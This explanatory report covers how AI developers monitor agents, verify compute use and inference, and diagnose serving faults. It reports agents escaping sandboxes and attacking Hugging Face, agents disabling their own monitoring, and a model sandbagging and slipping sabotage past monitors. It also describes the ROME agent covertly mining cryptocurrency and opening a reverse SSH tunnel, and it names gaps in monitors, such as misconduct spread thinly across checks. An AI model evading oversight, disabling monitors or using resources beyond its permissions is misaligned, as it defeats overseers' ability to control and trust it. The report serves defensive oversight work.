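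OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system as a cascade. Activation probes examine the traffic first, and OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear to the next layer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex use go straight to that layer.

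The random sample gives the operator a way to estimate what the probes miss:

estimated misses = problems found in the sample / share sampled.

If the probes cleared a million items and reviewers found ten problems in the 5% sample, the probes probably missed about 200. Because ten is a small count, the true figure could be from about 100 to 370. The estimate also leaves out problems the reviewers fail to recognise.

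In the second layer, a language model reviews the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. The investigator can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read the available transcripts from the whole task and run code in isolation to check the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents, such as a sandbox escape, and for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intended. Another layer of automated investigation comes before the human responders.

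The second layer focuses on recent activity because rereading a long history at every check takes a lot of computation. If a task ran to 10 million tokens and the reviewer reread everything after every 100,000, it would read about 50 times as much as if it read only the new part each time. Saving and reusing earlier computation would reduce the work, as it does for Anthropic's exchange classifier, but a task that long may not fit in the reviewer's context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once.

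The agent's context window is also limited. When it fills up, the agent summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. A monitor that received only the summary would miss whatever the agent left out. For reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, OpenAI therefore runs a check whenever an agent summarises its work, as well as at the end of each turn. The investigator can then read across several context windows.

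The investigator sees the whole history only if the reviewer has found something suspicious in part of it. If an agent spreads its misconduct thinly enough, every part may pass review, which is how single-action controls failed. Longer windows and the random sample reduce this risk but don't remove it.

Some monitoring happens before the agent acts. In Codex's auto-review mode, a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions, and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. OpenAI tested auto-review on records of the Hugging Face attack, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The trajectory monitor can catch sequences of actions that auto-review would approve one by one, but only later.

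### From alert to action

When checks run only at the end of a turn or when the agent summarises its work, a long turn can go unexamined for hours. OpenAI is therefore moving to checks at least every 30 minutes. The next check will then come at most 30 minutes after misconduct begins, and 15 minutes after on average if misconduct is equally likely to begin at any moment.

Human review adds to the delay. In the first version of the monitor, the person using the model decided whether a paused session could continue, and that person usually wants the task finished. Under the system OpenAI described in August, the company aims to notify security and research staff of alerts within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the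 test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

If checks run every half hour and everyone only just meets these targets, an agent could continue for up to 90 minutes. Staff can respond much faster, so the targets are a better guide to the worst case than to the normal one. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first getting data out of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI is working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page quickly.

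In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is stronger evidence than a replay because it happened in live training, on a problem that the monitor's designers had not chosen. But it is only one success, and OpenAI could not have reported any escapes that went unnoticed.

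OpenAI has also replayed the Hugging Face attack with the new system, which alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The 30-minute figure depends on what counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they extracted anything from Hugging Face. If that counts as the escape, the alert may have come well over a day after it. OpenAI had also studied the attack closely before the replay, so the system may do less well on a new kind of attack.

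Agents can also weaken monitoring when they work on the software around it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports two cases in October in which agents did this during ordinary engineering. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. The company admits it has no satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour.

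OpenAI has since instructed auto-review to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that monitoring is adequate, for every type of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. This would close a gap in coverage, because OpenAI had monitored the agents but not some of the new workloads they started.

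### What the chain of thought adds

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, can reveal the purpose of an action that looks ambiguous in a log. A network scan, for example, may be part of an assigned test or the start of an attack on someone else. In the Hugging Face transcripts, METR found agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Reasoning can also provide warning before an action occurs, which a record of tool calls cannot.

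Monitoring a model's reasoning can catch misconduct only if the model writes down signs of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to shape their reasoning when asked to. The company found this reassuring because such models would have trouble keeping signs of misconduct out of the text.

Astra, released six months later, has much more control. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on this ability, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview confirms that control increased and adds that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.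 OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

OpenAI emphasises that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the decline doesn't seem to be confined to such tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong forum post, quotes the system card as reporting lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include conditions where the model isn't pushed to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that the decline holds across most output lengths.

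The company's main reassurance is that Astra misbehaves less. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how much misconduct there is and how much of it the monitor catches. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of an older model's 100 bad actions and 40 of a newer model's. The newer model may have committed 50 bad actions, if the monitor still catches 80% of them, or 100, if it now catches only 40%. A lower detection rate is less likely when monitors also examine actions, but the flag count can't rule it out.

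OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The researchers studied two indirect measures, both of which they call imperfect. The first is how well a model can reason without writing anything down, since that leaves a monitor nothing to read. This ability improves as models get better at predicting text and with some changes to their architecture. The second is how well a model can control what it writes, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models have produced.

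Training can also directly make a model's reasoning less useful to monitors. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model may learn to leave misconduct out of the text while still committing it. In its October post, OpenAI treats this as a design problem to solve by monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide misconduct.

For now, OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took days of planning and experiment, should still leave plenty for a monitor to read. To catch misconduct that takes only a step or two, the operator will depend more on activation probes and records of the agent's actions.

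## Tracing compute use: resource alarms, metering and re-run requests

An operator can also learn what an agent did from records that the agent does not write, such as network traffic and machine load. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that such records exposed an agent mining cryptocurrency on its developers' hardware. Mining uses computing power to solve puzzles that pay out in digital coins, so anyone who mines on someone else's chips earns money at the owner's expense.

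### The mining alarm

The agent, ROME, carries out long programming tasks. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* gives its size as 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time. ROME was undergoing reinforcement learning when, early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic patterns that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

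The team first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own telemetry and training records. The outbound traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code, and the team found in the logs of those episodes that the agent had started the steps that produced the traffic.

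The logs are better evidence of an alert's cause than its timing is. Reinforcement learning usually runs many episodes at once. If 1,000 were running and each spent 5% of its time executing code, about 50 agents would be executing code at any moment. Every alert would then coincide with some agent's code execution, even if an intruder had caused the alert.

In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address. This is an encrypted connection that lets the outside machine access the server. Rules that block incoming connections do not stop it, because the server starts the connection.

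No task had called for mining or tunnels. The team describes them as side effects of training an agent to use tools, but does not report how much computing power was lost or how long the mining ran before the first alert. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) called the mining a "side hustle", which suggests more planning than the team's evidence supports.

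All this happened during ROME's training. The same telemetry works for deployed agents, because they also run code on cloud servers and a firewall examines their traffic in the same way. But alarms are harder to set for deployed agents. A training cluster has few reasons to contact outside addresses, so an unusual address stands out, whereas customers' agents may legitimately visit thousands of websites. And when an agent's tools run on the customer's own machines, their traffic doesn't pass through the provider's firewall.

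### Metering each account

An alarm on chip use alone would probably have missed ROME's mining, because chips are supposed to be busy during a training run. An operator has to compare several measurements to notice that busy chips are doing the wrong work.

The inference server counts tokens for billing. The scheduling software records chip-hours, the number of AI chips in use multiplied by the hours they run. Sensors in the chips or the power supply measure electricity use, and the firewall records how much data goes to each destination. Suppose an account's traffic stays at a billion tokens a day while the chip-hours used to serve it rise from 185 to 280. Its conversations may have grown longer, an update may have slowed the software, or the chips may also be doing other work. High power use with no tokens, plus a steady exchange of small messages with an unknown address, would point to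 cryptocurrency mining.

When customers share a chip, the operator can clearly attribute token counts to one account, but not chip-hours or power. Operators save money by processing many customers' inference requests on the same chip at once, so they have to estimate each customer's share of the chip's time and power. If they divide these by token count, a hidden workload appears as a small increase in everyone's share. Chip-hours and power are more reliable measures for customers who rent whole machines.

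An operator that meters use can also cap it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly cap on prompts, which makes self-running agents practical for the first time. When journalists find people using such agents for political sabotage, the company restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance. Such a cap can slow misuse before anyone has identified the accounts responsible, but it also slows legitimate customers.

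### Training, inference or something else

A chip's physical behaviour also shows what kind of work it is doing. To answer a request, a model only runs a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and then a weight update, so power and memory use follow a different pattern.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The readings contain no prompts, answers or weights, and collecting them does not measurably slow the work. A more detailed profiling tool would add 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

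Two researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. On ordinary workloads, a classifier distinguished training runs from other runs with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty.

Training is rare on chips reserved for inference, so most flags there would again be false. If one chip in 1,000 were training, about 97% of flags would be false. An operator can wait to see whether a flag persists, since a serious training run occupies many chips for days. But an unusual inference job may trigger the same false alarm at every check, so a persistent flag alone doesn't prove that a chip is being used for training.

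The classifier also needs training examples from hardware similar to the chips it will monitor. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%. Versions trained on consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. Accuracy also fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest unseen workloads that the pair had disguised.

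The machine's owner controls the software that reports these readings, so a dishonest owner could invent them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore measured power from outside. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 open models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier sorted traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen in training. The non-AI category matters for a case like ROME's, because a test that only detects training would put mining in the same class as inference.

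The most recognisable sign of training was the weight update, which causes a brief dip in power. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. After being trained on other disguises, the classifier detected at least 99% of attempts with three of them. With the fourth, it detected 48% to 88% of attempts, depending on the model, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule to detect the dip. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which is itself a deterrent. These results come from a single chip, so they may not show how well the method works across a data centre.

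Another approach, in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), is to time small test calculations on the chip. Other work on the chip delays these calculations, so the delay indicates how busy the chip is even if its own counters cannot be trusted.

### Running the request again

Power readings cannot show which model wrote an answer. A host could charge for the full model but serve a cheaper one, such as a quantized version that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts of the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of how it calls tools. The paper proposes that a verifier rerun a sample of logged requests and compare the results. A company can use the same check on its own servers, for example to confirm that every machine has returned to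 an earlier version after a rollback.

A verifier can repeat a request and check whether the answer is identical. Language models choose each token partly at random, but a verifier who has the seed, the starting value for the random numbers, can reproduce those numbers. Honest runs often give different answers even when they use the same seed.

Re-running a request can produce a different answer because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits of every result. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests are running. Occasionally the difference changes which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model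 picks, and everything after that token can change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, sent 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced 80 different answers.

Token-DiFR prevents one such difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison. The verifier gives its trusted copy of the model the prompt and the host's complete answer. At each position, the copy works out which token it would have chosen after the host's text so far. Reading a finished answer is also three to five times faster than writing one, because the model can process all the tokens together.

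For each possible token *i*, the model has a preference *ℓ*ᵢ, and the seed supplies a random number *g*ᵢ. At temperature *T*, which sets how much chance affects the choice, the token's total is

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T**g*ᵢ,

and the token with the highest total wins. The verifier's measure of disagreement is the total of its own winner minus the total of the token that the host served. If "grey" has 5.30 and "blue" has 5.29, and the host served "blue", the disagreement is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the host served a token with a total of 3.30, the disagreement is 2, and rounding is a much less likely explanation. The verifier averages this measure over many tokens and compares it with the range that honest machines produce.

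In tests on three open models, more than 98% of the tokens from honest machines matched the verifier's choice exactly. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished 4-bit models from the originals with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Karvonen and colleagues calculated this score at a false positive rate of 1%. Smaller changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when a host had compressed only the model's saved work on earlier text. The basic method could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one of the models when the machines used a mixture of chip types, because the honest machines differed too much from one another.

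A verifier needs less text if the host also records some of the model's activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens, since rounding affects large numbers least. These take up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full activations. The verifier recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ in rough size. Honest runs on different hardware and software differed in at most 28. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, so a threshold of 38 separated the altered runs from the honest ones.

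Ong and colleagues found no false positives or false negatives, but their hardware tests used 400 prompts, and zero errors on 400 independent prompts is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.7%. They also warn that small prompt edits and slight retraining are much harder to detect, and that the method may miss a switch to 8-bit numbers when hardware varies. Karvonen and colleagues found the method's fixed threshold unsuitable for detecting quantization. Their version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations differently and detects a 4-bit model from only two tokens, with a score above 0.999.

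Activation records show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text, a weakness the token comparison does not have. A host could have a small model write the answer, then run the full model over it once and save the correct activations. This would still use some compute, but less than having the full model write every token.

### How many requests to check

If a host replaces the model for everyone, a few answers are enough to reveal it. A host that cheats on only some requests is harder to catch. If 1% of requests go to the wrong model and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

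1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

But at a false positive rate of 1%, the same sample would produce about three false alarms, as many as the average number of real cases in it. The verifier would need a much stricter threshold, which would require longer answers.

The checks also have to continue over time. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a hosted service can switch machines, number formats or software between audits, so a good result last week is weak evidence about the service today.

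Re-running a model's answers can also expose theft of its weights. An intruder who controls an inference server could smuggle the weights out a little at a time through the choice of tokens in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes replaying answers on a separate, isolated server. In a test on the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a false positive rate of 0.01%, this cut the amount of data an intruder could hide in the answers to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

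If the 0.01% false-alarm rate applies to each token, false alarms build up as they do over an agent's steps, and a harmless stream of 50,000 tokens would almost certainly trigger at least one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that an earlier method raised an alarm on nearly every harmless stream. It proposes an "anytime-valid" test, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm under a fixed limit however long the stream runs. The new test caught every simulated thief who could not see the seed, but only some of those who could, so the operator has to protect the seed as well as the weights.

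Some companies avoid statistical tests by making inference exactly repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's description of its own system, claims bit-for-bit identical output, so the verifier only has to check whether two answers are equal. Both sides must use the same type of chip and the same software, which is difficult for a provider with a mixed fleet. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the host's hardware, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that, with one existing system, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check.

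### Do the totals add up?

Re-running covers only the requests in the log, so it cannot find work that the operator left out. To detect that work, a verifier needs compute accounting, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as measuring how much computing an operator did and checking that its declared uses explain most of it.

Take a service that runs a model with 100 billion active parameters. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second achieves only part of that in practice, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it achieves 30%, then 1,000 chips produce

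1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 86,400 / (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹¹ tokens a day,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. If the logs show only 1.1 × 10¹¹ tokens, about 15% of the computing is unexplained, as if 150 of the chips had spent the day on something else.

If the chips instead achieved 25% utilisation, they could have produced only 1.08 × 10¹¹ tokens, slightly fewer than were logged, and no compute would be unaccounted for. A change of five percentage points in utilisation, which the operator usually reports, is therefore enough to remove the apparent diversion. To detect a diversion of 1%, a verifier would have to know the utilisation to within 0.3 percentage points.

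Utilisation also changes with ordinary traffic. Suppose the model reads tokens four times as fast as it writes them, which is within the range Karvonen and colleagues give. If the share of tokens it reads falls from 50% to 40%, because customers send shorter documents or ask for longer answers, the same total number of tokens takes 12% more chip time. That would account for most of the gap in the example without any wrongdoing.

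An honest declaration can also omit some of the operations a chip performs. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and the operator may not count the repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier who counted the chips' actual operations would find a third of them missing from the declaration. Agreeing beforehand whether repeated operations count helps avoid this mismatch.

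The verifier can narrow the uncertainty by asking the operator to run the declared model on a few chips with typical requests, under observation, and measuring the tokens per chip-hour. The operator might run its software less efficiently during the test so that its chips appear to have less spare capacity. One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* avoids relying on the operator's figure by assuming the declared work ran efficiently and comparing the chip-hours it would have needed with the chip-hours actually used. An honest operator with slow software would then have to explain the difference.

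A gap in the account therefore justifies an inspection but does not prove a diversion, and an account that uses a low utilisation figure may balance despite one. Telemetry can help by showing whether 150 chips were training, and re-running a sample of requests can help reveal whether the operator filled its logs with answers the model did not generate.

How much a gap matters also depends on its absolute size. In 2023, the US government set 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for reporting a training run. At 30% utilisation, 15% of 1,000 chips, or 150 chips, would take about 70 years to reach that total, while 15% of 100,000 chips would take under nine months. Losing the use of 150 chips is still serious for a company worried about mining or stolen computing time.

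### Who can see what

Three parties could do this checking: the cloud provider, which owns the machines and rents them out; the model developer, which runs its service on them; and an outside verifier, such as a regulator or an auditor. The table shows the different evidence each can usually access.

| Evidence | Cloud provider | Model developer | Outside verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the end user | Often only the developer or a reseller | Its own customers, but not always theirs | Only what others disclose |
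| Prompts and answers | Usually not | Yes, unless it has agreed to keep none | A sample, if the developer shares it |
| Chip-hours and network traffic | Yes | For the machines it rents | Reports from the provider |
| Power | Yes | The chips' own readings | Its own sensor, with access to the building |
| Re-running requests | Only with the model's weights | Yes | Only with the weights and a trusted machine |

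The cloud provider is best placed to notice something like ROME's mining, because it controls the network and keeps records that a tenant cannot alter. Rahman and Tajdari note that a tenant controls its own software but not the underlying system or hardware. But a tenant could split a large training run among several providers to stay under a reporting threshold at each. Each provider would then have to recognise its part as training, and someone would have to add the parts together.

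Large companies often own their data centres, so there may be no separate provider to trace their compute use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing for inference and 20% for training while using the whole facility for one large training run. The paper proposes that chips count their own operations in a log that the owner cannot falsify. The log would take up only about 30 megabytes for a million sources of data. Making chips that their owner cannot tamper with would be harder.

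### Reporting and its costs

Cloud providers already meter their customers' compute use, so some researchers want them to keep records for governments and check what large customers do. A 2023 US executive order instead put the duty on developers, who also had to report their security practices. The government rescinded the order in January 2025.

Confidentiality is the more serious objection to provider reporting. A record of chip-hours can reveal when a company is training a new model or losing customers, even though it contains no prompts. Re-running requests exposes their text, and is impossible when a customer's contract forbids the provider to keep that text. Outside sensors may also pick up more than intended. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights. But they found that their classifier worked nearly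 as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second. A verifier could therefore record much less detail, which would presumably reduce the information available to steal.

The methods differ widely in cost. Chip telemetry is practically free. Re-running 1% of tokens would add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing bill, because models read much faster than they write. Activation records take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so the service in the accounting example would produce nearly 900 gigabytes a day, which a company with 1,000 AI chips can afford to store. Power sensors cost more, since someone has to install them, protect them from tampering and probably remain on site.

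A reasonable first step would be to require the easiest measurements, chip-hours and workload type, for the largest customers. Inspectors could then re-run requests or attach sensors if these figures are inconsistent. A developer that refuses to share its weights could re-run the requests on its own premises while an inspector watches.

### The American rule of November 2026

US law has since moved towards checking customers. In January 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country. In November 2026, the bureau announced a rule to close this gap in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing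 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of computing capacity to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The units measure "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chips in the accounting example work with 16-bit numbers, each counts for 16,000 units, and 750 of them reach the limit. Because the limit is based on capacity, it does not depend on how efficiently the customer uses the chips, which avoids the dispute over 25% or 30%.

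The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train models for restricted companies or supply models to them. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

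Confidentiality is already a practical problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity, and that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask. It also says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day transition.

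The rule is in force, but its terms may still change because the bureau is accepting comments for 60 days after publication. It works through licences and questions to customers and does not restore the general duty to report large training runs.

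## Finding and reversing faults in the serving system: Claude in 2025 and 2026

A provider can serve a model badly without knowing it. In August 2025, and again in March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse, and each time Anthropic eventually found three separate causes. All six were in the software and settings around the model, whose weights had not changed. Engineers can usually reverse such faults quickly once they have identified them, but finding the causes took much longer.

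### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It wants users to get equally good answers everywhere, so engineers have to check every change on each platform.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's routing software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025. Anthropic had set up these servers for a forthcoming context window of a million tokens, and they gave worse answers to short requests, for reasons the company doesn't explain. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the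 long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users could get poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but the rollout was not complete on the company's own platform and Vertex AI until 16 September, or on Bedrock until 18 September.

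On 25 August, engineers put a wrong setting on the TPU servers, which made the models occasionally give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the change.

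According to a status notice that Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, an update to the inference software degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic had rolled back the update for that model by the time of the notice. The dates match those of the corrupted output. If the cause was the same, Anthropic fixed the fault on one model but left it on another for five more days.

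### How the likeliest token disappeared

The remaining fault began on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) and affected how the software picks each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability such as 0.99, and chooses among them at random. The model is spread over many chips that each hold part of the list, so the chips must coordinate to find these tokens. Anthropic therefore used "approximate top-*k*", a fast method of finding the *k* most likely tokens that may get a few of the less likely ones wrong. Under some conditions, it returned completely wrong results and left out the most likely token.

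Losing that token changes the answer a good deal, because the others take over its share. If the likeliest token had probability *p*ₘₐₓ, each remaining token *i* goes from *p*ᵢ to

*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ₘₐₓ).

Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "located" 6% and "Lyon" 4%. Without "Paris" among the options, the probability of "Lyon" rises to 40%.

An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, when the model should always choose it. This happened because some steps rounded numbers more than others. The model computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. As a simplified example, suppose one step finds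 that the highest probability is 0.412, and another keeps only tokens that reach this figure but rounds to two digits. The best token now counts as 0.41, so it is dropped. Engineers added the workaround to fix this.

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. This exposed the fault in approximate top-*k*. The fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after the top-*k* operation and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

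Anthropic rolled back the code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the fault. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there. On 9 September, Anthropic told users in *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident on its status page, that it had resolved two bugs, one of which had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August. Engineers later switched to exact top-*k*, which was slightly less efficient but had become fast enough to use.

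InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on one piece of code). His criticism is reasonable for this fault because the most likely token must always stay on the list. A single violation proves that something is broken, without anyone judging the answer's quality. If the software broke the rule once in 1,000 choices, 3,000 checks would have a 95% chance of revealing it, and a few long answers contain that many tokens. But the test would have to run on TPUs with realistic batch sizes, because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

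### Why the usual checks missed them

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic began investigating in late August. Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, measures performance, has engineers try the result, and then deploys to a small canary group.

The benchmarks didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a stray Chinese character and then corrects it, it still gets full marks on a coding test that checks only whether the finished program works, but a user who sees the character will reasonably conclude that something is wrong.

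Anthropic doesn't explain why its canary groups gave no warning, but the faults suggest some reasons. The routing error was small at first and grew only after a later change to load balancing. The compiler fault depended on batch size, which may differ in a small or quiet group of servers. A canary group also reveals garbled answers only if someone checks for them, since they still count as successful requests. Faults that return errors are much easier to see. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported at 10:34 UTC that engineers had found the cause of a rise in errors, and at 10:40 that they had deployed a fix.

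User reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also stop engineers from reading most conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

### Testing everything or testing one group of servers

Statistics made the early fault hard to find as well. Suppose that 10% of requests normally fail in some way a user would notice, and that 30% fail on faulty servers. If a share *s* of traffic goes to the faulty servers, the overall failure rate is

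0.10 + 0.20*s*.

When the fault affects 0.8% of traffic, failures rise from 10% to 10.16%. If users report one failure in 1,000, a million requests would normally produce about 100 reports, and the fault would add fewer than two. Chance moves that count up or down by about ten. When the fault affects 16% of traffic, it would add 32 reports, enough to notice. Complaints in August developed in roughly this way.

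Grading a sample of answers has the same problem. To compare two failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, an operator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

samples in each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| What the operator compares with healthy service | Failure rates | Samples needed per group |
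|---|---|---|
| All traffic, with 0.8% going to faulty servers | 10% and 10.16% | About 556,000 |
| All traffic, with 16% going to faulty servers | 10% and 13.2% | About 1,570 |
| The faulty servers alone | 10% and 30% | About 60 |

The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a fault that affects a tenth as much traffic takes roughly a hundred times as many samples. Testing each group of servers separately is therefore a much better way to find small faults than enlarging the benchmark.

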